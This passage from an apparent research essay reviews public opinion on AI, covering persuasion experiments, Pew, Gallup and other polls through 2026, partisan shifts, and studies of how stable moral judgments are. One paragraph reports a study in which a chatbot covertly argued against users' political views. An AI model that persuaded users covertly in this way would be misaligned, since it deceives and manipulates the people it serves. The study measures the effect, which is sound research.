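A warning can also raise concern without leading people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for organizations that campaign on or study AI, argue that extinction messages have not produced lasting public mobilization, and that people respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health. This is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's result, since being concerned takes much less effort than joining a campaign.

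Hou and colleagues gave a separate group of 97 people three articles about catastrophic risks, mainly to check that reading could change opinions at all. Afterward, people took a less positive view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The first result is more convincing because people answered the same question both times. The questions about safety testing were different before and after, so the drop in confidence may reflect the new questions rather than a change in opinion. There was no clear evidence that views changed on whether humans could lose control of AI, even though that is much closer to the subject of the articles.

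The most dramatic figures come from a study with a weaker design. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed the audience before and after a March 2026 Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes, and Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. Of roughly 180 attendees, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similar catastrophe rose from about 50% to about 70%.

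The median makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The average rose only from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. Still, 29 people raised their estimate and only 6 lowered it. If people had been answering at random, about as many would have gone down as up, so something at the event probably pushed their estimates up.

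The survey cannot show why answers changed after the talk. There was no control group, the speaker was one of the researchers, and people who had just heard him may have felt expected to give a higher number, even in an anonymous poll. They had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Even before the talk, their median was ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given to a similar question, although the Harvard wording included the assumption that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

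Kestin and Soares report that newcomers changed most. Sixty percent of those who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, compared with 22% of those who had heard a great deal. Learning would produce this pattern, since newcomers have the most to learn. But respondents were asked about their prior familiarity only after the event. Those who found the talk eye-opening might have concluded that they had known little beforehand, and this alone could create some of the pattern.

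### When people hear both sides

Most of these experiments present one side's argument without a reply, which rarely happens in real political debate. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested competing messages on urban growth and on an extremist group's right to hold a rally. They found that competition changed framing effects but did not remove them, and that the quality of a message mattered more than how often people encountered it. Repeating a weak argument for AI regulation would therefore not be enough to overcome a strong objection.

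Among the large AI experiments, Battiston's balanced statement comes closest to testing competing arguments. It raised demand for intervention by 4.0 points, compared with a midpoint of about 2.1 between the optimistic and pessimistic effects. The gap is small enough to be due to chance. People given both sets of arguments ended up between those given only one, as if the arguments had partly canceled out. The test of competition is imperfect, though, because a single politician presented both sides, rather than two politicians attacking each other.

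For *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation had 1,202 adults read a briefing on AI, its benefits and the concerns about it. They then considered proposals for regulation one at a time. The first would require AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, to pass a government test before use. Respondents read five arguments for it and five against, alternating between the two sides, and rated how convincing each one was before giving their verdict. Experts from both sides of the debate had reviewed the text for balance and checked that it used their strongest arguments.

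Each of the five objections convinced a majority (59% to 69%), but the arguments in favor convinced more people (77% to 84%), and 79% ended up supporting the test. At least 43% must have found both sides convincing, since the first argument in favor persuaded 83% and the first objection 60%. On Zaller and Feldman's account, people with mixed considerations should be the easiest to move, yet a large majority still supported the test after hearing the objections.

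Respondents also rated the proposal from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable". Only 70% gave it more than 5, so at least nine of the 79 percentage points of support came from people who found the proposal tolerable at best.

We can see what the briefing changed by comparing these results with a later survey by the same organization, which asked about nearly the same proposals without a briefing or arguments. The Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports on 2,509 adults surveyed in February 2026. The table also includes the organization's earlier briefed survey of 3,610 registered voters, with figures from *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

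| Proposal | Briefed, February 2024 | Briefed, summer 2025 | Unbriefed, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government test before AI can make important decisions about people | 81% | 79% | 78% |
| Government audits of such AI programs already in use | 77% | 78% | 74% |
| Labels on all public deepfakes | 83% | 80% | 86% |
| Ban on deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 84% | 80% | 82% |
| Treaty against weapons that fire without a human decision | 81% | 74% | 79% |

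The unbriefed results differ from those of 2025 by one to six points, and not always in the same direction, so briefed and unbriefed opinion look almost the same here. This is some evidence that majority support for regulation does not depend on people being unaware of the objections.

However, the comparison is not an experiment, because it involves different people at different times and the questions differed. In the briefed version, for example, the weapons treaty included a United Nations agency that would inspect American weapons. In the short version, the Program for Public Consultation mentioned the aims of the tests and audits, such as protecting privacy and preventing bias, but not their drawbacks, so the unbriefed respondents had read a small argument in favor and none against.

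The choice of proposals matters too. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Common Ground in the Battlegrounds?* (2026), the organization chose the 2026 questions because the proposals had won support from both parties in its earlier briefed surveys. This excludes proposals that sound good until people hear the objections, which are the most worrying case. The problem may be small for AI, since all the AI proposals in the 2025 survey release had majorities in both parties. But those proposals would all add regulation, and the results might have varied more if the list had included proposals to remove it. A firmer test would brief a random half of one sample and ask everyone the same questions.

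Having to choose between two attractive options can change people's answers more than hearing arguments does. In the unbriefed 2026 survey, 77% favored working toward an international treaty to regulate large-scale AI programs. When Fox News (2026) asked registered voters in May whether the United States should coordinate with other countries or act independently, 51% chose coordination and 49% independence. Someone can like the idea of a treaty and still prefer that her country act independently.

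In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of invented regulatory plans. The plans varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether the rules were national or international. Americans again showed no clear preference between national and international rules, but clearly preferred safety to innovation. Across all seven countries, people were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a plan that put safety first than one that put innovation first.

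Everyone in this study read a balanced introduction to AI's benefits and risks, so the study cannot show how such information affects people. The preference for safety was about equally strong for AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, but the preference for government control over company control appeared only for policing and warfare. A developer or legislator could therefore generalize from one use of AI to another more reliably about the preference for safety than about the preference for government control.

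### How long the effects last

Framing effects that disappear within days are a problem for pollsters but would hardly change public opinion. Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later and found no remaining differences between the groups on whether politicians should intervene or on any specific policy. They compare this with earlier research in which the effects of emphasis faded quickly and those of information lasted longer.

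The follow-up was too small to rule out a lasting effect. If the groups shrank evenly, each had about 700 to 850 people, and chance alone could produce a gap of nearly five points between two of them. The pessimistic statement had originally raised demand for intervention by 6.7 points, so a lasting effect of three points could easily have gone undetected. Donald Trump's election and the collapse of the German government had also given people other things to think about in the meantime. The safest conclusion is that most of the effect wore off.

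These experiments also ensure that people see the message, which isn't guaranteed in ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment with 3,160 people. A chatbot that covertly argued against users' views on universal basic income (regular government payments to everyone) moved those views by only 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade, since the subject never came up with 40% of its users.

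A side experiment in the same study suggests that a conversation can have a more lasting effect than a politician's statement. Velez and colleagues paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave both sides. Those who heard the praise were more favorable toward social media by 0.17 standard deviations right afterward and by 0.10 three weeks later. Three weeks is much shorter than Battiston's two months, though, and nobody has yet followed up conversations about AI itself for that long.

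## How opinion has moved with the news since 2021

The politicians' statements in Battiston's experiment reached each person once, and most of their effect had worn off two months later. News about AI reaches people repeatedly over years, and pollsters can look for its effects by asking the same question throughout that time.

### Six waves of one question

In November 2021, Pew Research Center first asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more excited, more concerned or equally both. The table shows the results of every wave through June 2026, taken from Pew's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). The last four columns show the share of each age group who were more concerned.

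| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited | Ages 18–29 | Ages 30–49 | Ages 50–64 | Ages 65+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% | 31% | 34% | 41% | 43% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% | 29% | 34% | 43% | 45% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% | 42% | 48% | 59% | 61% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% | 39% | 47% | 56% | 59% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% | 47% | 48% | 52% | 56% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |

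Nearly the whole rise came between the 2022 and 2023 waves. Pew did the 2022 interviews in December, weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the 2023 wave was the first after chatbots became widely known. It also followed the open letter calling for a pause. Since then the total has stayed within two points of its 2023 level, although the technology has changed a great deal in those three years.

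A change in question wording may explain part of the early rise in concern. Roser notes that in 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs" and first explained that they learn human tasks such as recognizing speech or pictures. This description sounds fairly harmless and may have held concern down. If Pew had changed the wording by December 2022, the change probably mattered little, because concern had risen by only one point. If Pew changed it in 2023, the new wording could account for some of the 14-point jump.

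Other repeated questions did not all level off. Gallup (2026) found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports that confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI hardly moved in Fox News polls, going from 39% in 2023 to 36% in 2026. Pew asks about feelings and Gallup about effects, so people who tried chatbots may have come to think AI less harmful without feeling any easier about it, though this is a guess. Both series show that Americans were about as negative in 2026 as in 2023.

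### What a flat total can hide

Pew's overall figure for concern about AI was 52% in both 2023 and 2026, but concern rose by 13 points among adults under 30 and fell by 12 among people aged 50 to 64. The latest wave had fewer than 3,500 respondents, split into four age groups, so a five-point change within a group could be chance, but changes of 12 or 13 points are too large for that.

People also move from one age group to the next, but this explains little of the change; many young people must have changed their minds. Those who joined the youngest group over the three years were 18 to 20 by the end and made up about a quarter of it. If the share who were more concerned than excited had stayed at the 2023 average of 42% among the rest of the group, it would have to be 94% among the newcomers to bring the group up to 55%.

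Far more people could have changed their minds than the age-group figures show. If 52 of 100 people are more concerned, 48 of the concerned people could relax while all 48 of the others became concerned, and the total would still be 52. An unchanged total is therefore compatible with anywhere from 0 to 96 of the 100 people changing their minds, and only repeated interviews with the same people can narrow that range.

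Worry about jobs may explain some of the difference between age groups. Pew found that the share of adults expecting AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64% in 2024 to 71% in 2026. Among adults under 30, that share rose 12 points and general concern about AI rose 16. Among those aged 30 to 49, the increases were 8 and 4 points. Among those 65 and over, the share expecting fewer jobs rose 5 points and concern did not change, while among those aged 50 to 64 the share rose 3 points and concern fell 9. The age groups rank in the same order on both measures, which would happen by chance one time in 24. But the 50-to-64 group became less concerned overall even though slightly more of them expected job losses, so something besides jobs was reassuring them.

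### The warnings of September 2026

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* reported that month that public attention to AI risk had surged. Attention seems to have peaked in the middle of the month. On September 16, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) linked a new poll to warnings from industry figures, and on September 18, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* mentioned a series of warnings that week. The Associated Press reported that leaders of AI companies were also calling for a slowdown, while President Trump opposed one, arguing that China would gain.

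In the poll that The Express Tribune reported, about two-thirds of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) covers a Politico poll on the same subject, and the "now" in its headline suggests that concern has risen. But high concern just after a warning is evidence of a change only if someone also measured concern beforehand.

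Several pollsters published results from before and after the warnings. Quinnipiac repeated a question it had asked in March. YouGov (2026) polled for *The Economist* in February and again on September 18–21, when it published *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). CBS News published *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) in May and *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) on September 18. AP-NORC asked about the pace of AI development on September 24–28 (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), and YouGov (2026) had asked nearly the same question in May.

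| Pollster | Before the warnings | After the warnings | Same question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | March: 55% expect more harm than good in daily life, 34% more good | September: 53% and 34% | Yes |
| YouGov, for *The Economist* | February: 58% have little or no trust in AI, 63% expect fewer jobs | September 18–21: 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans call AI's risks very serious | No |
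| CBS News | May: 65% expect fewer jobs, two-thirds doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use | September: most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people | No |
| YouGov, then AP-NORC | May: 71% say AI is developing too fast | September 24–28: 64% | Similar, from different pollsters |

Only Quinnipiac's comparison is clean, and it shows no rise. Its two samples had 1,397 and 1,202 people, so it could have missed a real change of up to about four points. The question is also about harm in people's day-to-day lives, and someone newly worried about extinction in 2050 has no strong reason to answer it differently. Quinnipiac had already reported in March that an increasing number of Americans saw more harm than good. The increase it recorded therefore came before the warnings, and it measured no further increase over the six months that included them.

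The two polls on pace show why comparing different pollsters is risky. The share of Americans who said AI was developing too fast was seven points lower in the second poll, which followed a month of warnings about human extinction. The drop is much more likely to come from the pollsters reaching different people than from the warnings, since AP-NORC used a probability sample and YouGov draws on an opt-in panel. Almost all of the difference was among Republicans, of whom 68% said "too fast" in May and 54% in September, compared with 77% and 76% of Democrats. Trump's stand against a slowdown may have moved Republicans, but the two panels may also recruit different kinds of Republicans.

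YouGov's headline about quickly rising concern is harder to check against its February poll, because those results were about trust, jobs and the economy and provide no baseline for how serious people thought AI's risks were. Opinion on jobs and the economy was fairly steady before the warnings, with no significant change since September 2025.

Fear of extinction itself clearly rose among liberals. In YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, published in September 2026, 61% of liberals were concerned that AI would cause the end of humanity, up from 42% in 2023, while the share of conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%. The design of the questionnaire probably does not explain the 2023 level. When YouGov asked again that year, it first asked about the chance of humanity ending from any cause and moved the question about a pause later, and the result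 was much the same.

But those readings are three years apart, and concern did not rise steadily between them. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey of 1,110 adults in which 36% were concerned about AI ending the human race, ten points below YouGov's April 2023 figure for a nearly identically worded question. Fear of extinction had apparently subsided after the first wave of publicity. These surveys don't show how much of the liberals' 19-point increase came in September 2026 and how much in the year or two before.

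Even a perfect repeat of a question could not identify the cause of a change:

change in the result = effect of the event + effect of everything else that happened in between + differences between the samples and questionnaires + random error

Between March and September 2026, Americans also heard about layoffs, data centers and an election campaign. Results can also move a lot between polls with the same wording, as in 2023, when support for a six-month pause fell eight points between two YouGov polls. Interviewing a few hundred people every day in September 2026 could have helped narrow down the causes, because a rise that starts the morning after a resignation has fewer possible explanations than a rise over six months.

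It is not known whether concern had receded by November. The Ipsos poll reported by ABC News was conducted October 9–13, about four weeks after the warnings. It found that 57% considered AI bad for society, but that finding does not show whether the rise in concern was lasting or already fading. Gallup's monthly question about the country's most important problem is too coarse to help. The drop after 2023 is a reason to expect some fading, but new warnings could have offset it.

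### Democrats overtake Republicans

On September 16, Pew published *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI and its impact on jobs*. According to Roser's notes on his sources, Pew did the interviews on June 22–28, so the finding was not a reaction to the warnings, which came later. In that survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, counting independents who lean toward each party.

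A year earlier the parties had been level, with 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans more concerned, according to the Pew analysis in prorevnews' *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026). From 2021 until then, Republicans had been more concerned. Democrats overtook them in the latest year because Democrats became more worried while Republicans barely moved. Each party's half of the sample has perhaps 1,700 people, so the Democrats' five-point rise is only slightly more than chance could produce. But other polls also find Democrats more worried. YouGov (2026) found in February and March that 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned about technology ending humanity.

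People who know little about an issue often take their position from politicians they trust, but many voters don't know where their leaders stand on AI. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16, asked whether Trump put innovation or safety first. Among Republicans, 42% said innovation, 28% said safety and 30% were not sure. While 77% of Republicans approved of how he was doing his job, only 40% approved of his AI policy, and 42% had no opinion on it.

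Many Republican voters also disagreed with him. In the same poll, 73% of them put safety ahead of innovation, close to the 80% of Democrats who did, and 54% of Republicans in the AP-NORC survey thought AI was developing too fast. Republican politicians were themselves divided, so voters who wanted to follow the party would have had trouble identifying its position. Tech Brew (2025) described a growing split between the party's populists and its Silicon Valley allies, and in the summer of 2025, 99 senators voted down a moratorium on state regulation of AI.

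Neither party has won much trust on AI. In July 2026, Daniller and colleagues found that 22% of adults agreed with Democrats on AI policy, 23% with Republicans and 51% with neither. In the AP-NORC poll that September, 23% chose Democrats as the party they trusted to do a good job on AI, 21% chose Republicans and 39% trusted neither. The two polls asked different questions, and about the same share chose a party in each, so the drop from 51% to 39% doesn't show that people have started to take sides.

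The timing of the partisan shift in worry about AI fits the change of president better than it fits what leaders have said about AI. Republicans were more worried than Democrats while Joe Biden was president, the parties were level five months after Trump took office, and Democrats were more worried a year after that. People may worry less about AI when they expect their own side to be in charge of it. In CBS News' May poll, most Democrats and independents doubted that government policy would make sure AI was used appropriately, while Republicans were generally divided.

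Democrats may also be reacting against Trump's enthusiasm for AI, or they may be responding to news about jobs, since young adults, whose concern rose most, lean Democratic. YouGov's headline about Britain slightly supports the news explanation, because British voters have no American party to follow and their worry was rising too. An experiment could separate the explanations by telling a random half of the respondents what Trump has said about AI before asking everyone the same question.

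### Whether the changes make sense

The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro defended the public's judgment in *The Rational Public* (1992), after examining about half a century of repeated survey questions on American policy. They accepted that many individuals know little and answer inconsistently, but argued that random errors cancel out, so the public as a whole can still hold steady opinions. They found that collective opinion was usually stable, seldom swung back and forth, and mostly changed in understandable ways in response to events or new information. Different groups also tended to move in the same direction at about the same time, a pattern they called "parallel publics". They acknowledged that the public can be wrong when politicians or the press mislead it.

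Pew's plateau since 2023 is weak evidence that people hold settled attitudes, because guessing would produce much the same result. If 1,000 people tossed coins each year to decide whether to say they were concerned about AI, the share saying yes would nearly always fall between 47% and 53%. The 14-point jump is more informative because independent guesses could not produce it, so something must have pushed many people the same way.

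The jump fits Page and Shapiro's account well. Between 2021 and 2023, concern rose by 11 to 18 points in all four of Pew's age groups, people had an obvious new reason to think about AI, and the increase lasted. After 2023, concern no longer moved in the same direction across the groups. Its rise among the young is understandable, since they had more reason than most to worry about finding work, but there is no comparably clear reason why it fell among people aged 50 to 64. Gallup's figure, which fell from 40% to 31% and then returned to 39%, is also closer to the back-and-forth movement that Page and Shapiro considered uncommon.

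A fair test of Page and Shapiro has to start with a prediction, because an explanation that would fit any result gets no support from the one that occurred. An observer could explain Gallup's numbers after the fact by supposing that people calmed down once they had used chatbots and became alarmed again when companies began to cut jobs. But if the figure had risen in 2025 instead, the same observer could have cited the job cuts a year earlier.

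September 2026 could have provided a test of whether people respond to the content of the news. If they do, warnings about extinction should raise fear of extinction more than they raise expectations of harm in daily life. Quinnipiac's unchanged figure for daily life fits half of that prediction. To test the other half, pollsters would have had to ask about extinction in the same words in August and late September.

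Expectations about jobs are the strongest evidence that the public is responding sensibly to events. Pew found that pessimism about jobs increased in every age group between 2024 and 2026. The share of people expecting fewer jobs rose from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026 in Gallup's polling, and by 14 points in Quinnipiac's over about the same period. YouGov found no significant change between September 2025 and February 2026, but that is a much shorter interval. People can see layoffs and automated checkouts for themselves, but they also read the same stories about both. If those stories exaggerate AI's role, every pollster's results will include the same error.

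## Whether the same people give the same answers twice

Pew's total has been flat since 2023, but many people or none could have changed their minds in that time, because polls that use a new sample each time measure only the net change. Interviewing the same people twice shows how many switched in each direction. It doesn't show why they switched, since one person may have learned something and another may have answered carelessly.

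Some of the most detailed repeated interviews that bear on AI are about who should get a donated kidney. Donated kidneys are scarce, and an AI system could help choose between patients according to what people consider fair. To find out what that is, researchers show people pairs of invented patients and ask which one should get the only kidney available. Developers use much the same method when they ask people which of two chatbot replies they prefer, and in both cases people usually answer only once.

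### Ten sessions on who should get a kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested whether asking people once is enough to learn their moral preferences. In two studies, people judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared in every session, and in the second study they appeared twice per session. To make people less likely to recognize the repeated pairs, the researchers randomly switched the patients' sides of the screen and changed the order of their details. The samples were small, with 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second after excluding those who gave fewer than half of the requested answers.

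Stability here means the share of a person's answers to a given pair that matched that person's more frequent choice. On the easy pairs, where nearly everyone favored the same patient, people made their usual choice at least 99% of the time. In one of the hard pairs, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and supported an elderly relative. The second was obese, would gain 20 years, had waited three years and could work twice as many hours. The choices split 53% to 47%, and people departed from their usual choice 14% of the time. This rate ranged from 10% to 14% across the four pairs that divided people, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10% to 18%. Only 5 of the 52 people in the second study gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

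These percentages understate how often two answers from the same person differ. If someone makes her usual choice 86% of the time, two of her answers will differ about 24% of the time (2 × 0.86 × 0.14). Because some people never wavered and others wavered a lot, the average for this pair of patients is lower, about 20%. That is close to the 23% that Jenke and King found when they asked the same question twice in one questionnaire.

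Boerstler and colleagues looked for the cause of the changed answers. Haste does not seem to explain them, because people took longer over them (13.7 seconds on average for the pair above, compared with 9.1 seconds for their usual answers). Accidental selections are also an unlikely cause, because the second study asked people to confirm every choice, and they went back less than 2% of the time. The number of details to compare does not explain the changes alone, because the patients in one easy pair differed on all five details and people still made their usual choice 99% of the time.

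The best explanation was that some cases were close calls. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight she gave to each detail, and then added up the weighted details to get a score for each patient. The standard model for such choices assumes that

log(chance of choosing A ÷ chance of choosing B) = score of A − score of B

where log is the natural logarithm. With equal scores, the person chooses A half the time. A gap of 1 raises that to 73%, a gap of 2 to 88% and a gap of 3 to 95%. On the hard pairs, people whose scores for the two patients were further apart did answer more consistently (a correlation of 0.43).

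In this model, a person whose priorities never change will still answer a close case differently on different days. This complicates training an AI system on such answers, because the close cases that reveal the most about where a person draws the line are also the ones she answers least reliably.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each session's 60 answers, to see whether people were changing how they decided. Two models of the same person agreed on about 80% of all possible pairs of patients, and models of two different people agreed on about 74%. The researchers also invented respondents who followed one fixed rule without error, and the models of these respondents agreed with each other about 88% of the time. They concluded that real people probably changed their way of deciding between sessions. That doesn't follow, because people with fixed priorities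 who sometimes wavered on close calls would also fall short of 88%. A fairer comparison would have given the invented respondents as much random error as real people.

### A larger study

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), by several of the same researchers, used a similar design with many more people. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 404 gave valid answers in at least three of the five sessions, which were typically about two days apart. Each patient description now had eight details, including past violent crimes and drinking habits. On average, people departed from their usual choice between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the case. They were steadiest when seven of the eight details favored the same patient. People who keep coming back and pass attention checks are probably more careful than the rest, so the public may be less steady than these participants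 were.

Keswani and colleagues found some evidence that people's way of deciding changed over time. The longer the gap between two sessions, the less the models of those sessions agreed. Random error alone would reduce agreement by the same amount whatever the gap, so something else was probably changing too. But the correlation was only −0.12, so the length of the gap explained little of the variation in agreement.

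Keswani and colleagues then divided people at the median on the steadiness of their answers and of their models, which put 147 people in the steadier half on both measures and 153 in the less steady half on both. The steadiest people increasingly relied on the one detail that mattered most to them. The estimated weights shifted the most among the least steady, and they report that this shift grew strongly over the sessions (a correlation of 0.74). But their measure adds up the squared changes from each session to the next, so it can only grow, even for someone who answers at random. The faster growth in this group than in the others is more informative, but random error could produce that too.

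Models trained on one person's answers made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for the group with the least consistent answers than for the group with the most consistent. The gap was 5 points for GPT-2, an old language model that the researchers trained on everyone's answers together, but GPT-2 made more errors than the individual models in every group. Inconsistent answers make some errors unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict random variation.

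When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on one session from a person in the least steady group, its predictions were less accurate the further ahead they went. This was clear for three of the four sessions they trained on and borderline for the fourth. Constant random error would make a model just as inaccurate the next day as the next week, so these people's choices seem to have drifted.

### Changes of mind and noise

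Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability was not just noise, because it was greater for difficult cases and among people who weighed more details. This argument is weaker than the one from time, because noise would also change more answers when a case is close. Their measure of difficulty may also create part of the link between difficulty and instability, because someone who answers erratically gets small estimated weights, which make all of that person's cases look close.

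Choices alone cannot show why a person changed. The people who came to rely on a single detail may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of reading eight details. A developer would need to give more weight to later answers in the first case and to earlier answers in the second. If the changes are random, it would be best to average all the answers.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, tested whether people had reasons for changing their answers. They gave 288 people, nearly all British, six dilemmas in which sacrificing one person would save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should make the sacrifice, and rated the same dilemmas again about a week later. The correlation between the two ratings averaged 0.66, and 14% of ratings crossed from one side of the scale to the other. In a third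 round, 241 of the participants also gave usable answers.

Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong reasoned that a considered change of mind should last. But people who had changed a rating between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change it again in the third. Considered changes should also be more common among people who enjoy thinking and are open to opposing evidence, but questionnaires on thinking style predicted almost nothing about who changed their ratings.

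Finally, they asked people whether they had changed their minds after thinking about the dilemmas or discussing them, and 16% said they had. Those people made between 16% and 19% of all the changes, so they changed their ratings hardly more often than everyone else. Self-reports are fallible, and people may forget their reasons within a week. But all three tests suggest that most short-term changes in moral judgments are noise.

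### Questionnaires about AI in general

Researchers who measure general attitudes toward AI usually average the answers to many questions, which gives steadier results. Stein, Messingschlager and colleagues (2024), in *Attitudes Towards AI*, developed a twelve-question scale called ATTARI-12. It covers what people think about AI, how they feel about it and how they expect to act toward it, with equal numbers of positive and negative statements. They gave it twice to 150 German students, about a month apart, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.80.

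Averaging helps because a person may misread one question in a way that makes her look too favorable and another in a way that makes her look too critical, and these errors partly cancel. In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) averaged many questions on one broad subject, such as the government's role in the economy, from American election surveys and found that people's positions became much more stable. Stability rose steadily with the number of questions and could approach that of party identification, which is among the most stable things political scientists measure. The averaged positions were also much better at explaining how people voted. These results support Achen's view that much of the instability Converse found came from the questions.

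A standard formula gives the expected gain. If each question has reliability *r* and the errors are unrelated, the average of *k* questions has reliability

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

If *r* = 0.4, the value that fits Converse's panel if nobody's attitude changed, averaging the answers to five questions gives a reliability of 0.77. Ten questions give 0.87 and twenty give 0.93, so twenty poor questions can together make a good measure. But the average measures a broader attitude than any single question does. It may show reliably that someone wants more regulation of AI in general without showing whether they want audits, licenses or a ban.

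Averaging also cannot remove an error that affects all the answers in the same way. A student who has just caught a chatbot inventing a source may answer all twelve questions more harshly that day. Based only on how consistent the students' answers were within each session, we would expect a correlation of about 0.90 between the two sessions if nothing had changed, but the actual correlation was 0.80. The difference may come from passing moods or from real changes in attitude during the month, and we cannot tell these apart from two interviews.

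Many people can also switch sides even when the correlation is 0.80. If scores follow a bell curve, about 20% of people, or arccos(0.80)/π, move to the other side of the median. Two answers to the hard kidney pair differed about as often. Most people who cross the median start close to it, so a poll that forced people to say whether they were for or against AI would make a fairly stable attitude look quite unstable.

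Retest correlations also don't detect changes that everyone shares. If every student's score had dropped by half a point, the correlation would still have been 0.80. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for over a year and found that their positive and negative attitudes toward AI both weakened on average, while they reported growing more dependent on it. ATTARI-12 might not show that weakening, because it combines positive and negative statements into one score, and the two declines could cancel out.

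Evidence over longer periods is thin. In *Assessing the Psychometric Properties of Two Instruments Measuring Attitudes Towards AI*, Vo, Chen and Woode (2026) report a 2023 survey of 1,076 Australian adults and a retest of 426 of them after six months. They describe the reliability of both questionnaires as strong overall, citing four of the five questions on one and 12 of the 20 on the other. But they calculated reliability only among people whose attitudes toward AI were stable. This is a sensible way to check a questionnaire because it keeps real change from being mistaken for error, but it leaves out people whose attitudes changed, so it can't show how many people's attitudes are stable.

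### Values as anchors

Attitudes toward AI might also be stable because they rest on values that people keep for years. In *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?*, O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues (2022) surveyed 3,524 American adults in May 2021 and measured four such values with four questions each: individualism (the belief that people should look after themselves without interference), egalitarianism (support for more equality between groups), general aversion to risk, and skepticism about technology. The table shows how much of the variation in answers about AI the study's statistical model explained with and without these values. Both versions included characteristics such as age, education and politics.

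| What people judged | Variation explained with values | Variation explained without values |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI will benefit them personally | 27% | 13% |
| Whether AI will benefit society | 26% | 11% |
| Whether they support the use of AI | 47% | 46% |
| Whether AI should be carefully managed | 24% | 9% |
| Whether the government should regulate AI | 20% | 8% |

Adding people's values to the model at least doubled how much it could explain, except on the use of AI. In that case, the model already included how much people expected to gain from AI, which predicted most of what their values would have predicted.

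If people answered at random, their answers would not be related to their values or to anything else. The results therefore put a rough lower limit on the part of each answer that isn't random, which is about a fifth for regulation. They give little indication of whether the other four-fifths is noise or settled opinion with other sources.

A link between values and attitudes toward AI is only indirect evidence that the attitudes are stable, because O'Shaughnessy and colleagues interviewed each person once. The values themselves may have changed by the next year. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues assume in their model that values shape attitudes toward AI and not the reverse, but acknowledge that models with other assumptions could fit the data equally well. One of the values also overlaps with the attitudes it is supposed to explain, since agreeing that "I feel uncomfortable about new technologies"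 comes close to stating an attitude toward AI.

People can also use their values to answer questions they have never thought about, as some did when they judged the Monetary Control Act by their dislike of inflation. The 2021 survey offers slight evidence of this. The public's support for using and governing AI was similar across six applications, from medical diagnosis to weapons, while the views of 425 graduate students who had just taken a course on AI varied more. Many members of the public may have been judging technology in general. Such answers could be stable until people learned what a particular application does, and O'Shaughnessy and colleagues expect that public attitudes may change considerably as people become better informed.

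### Whether general attitudes are steadier than single verdicts

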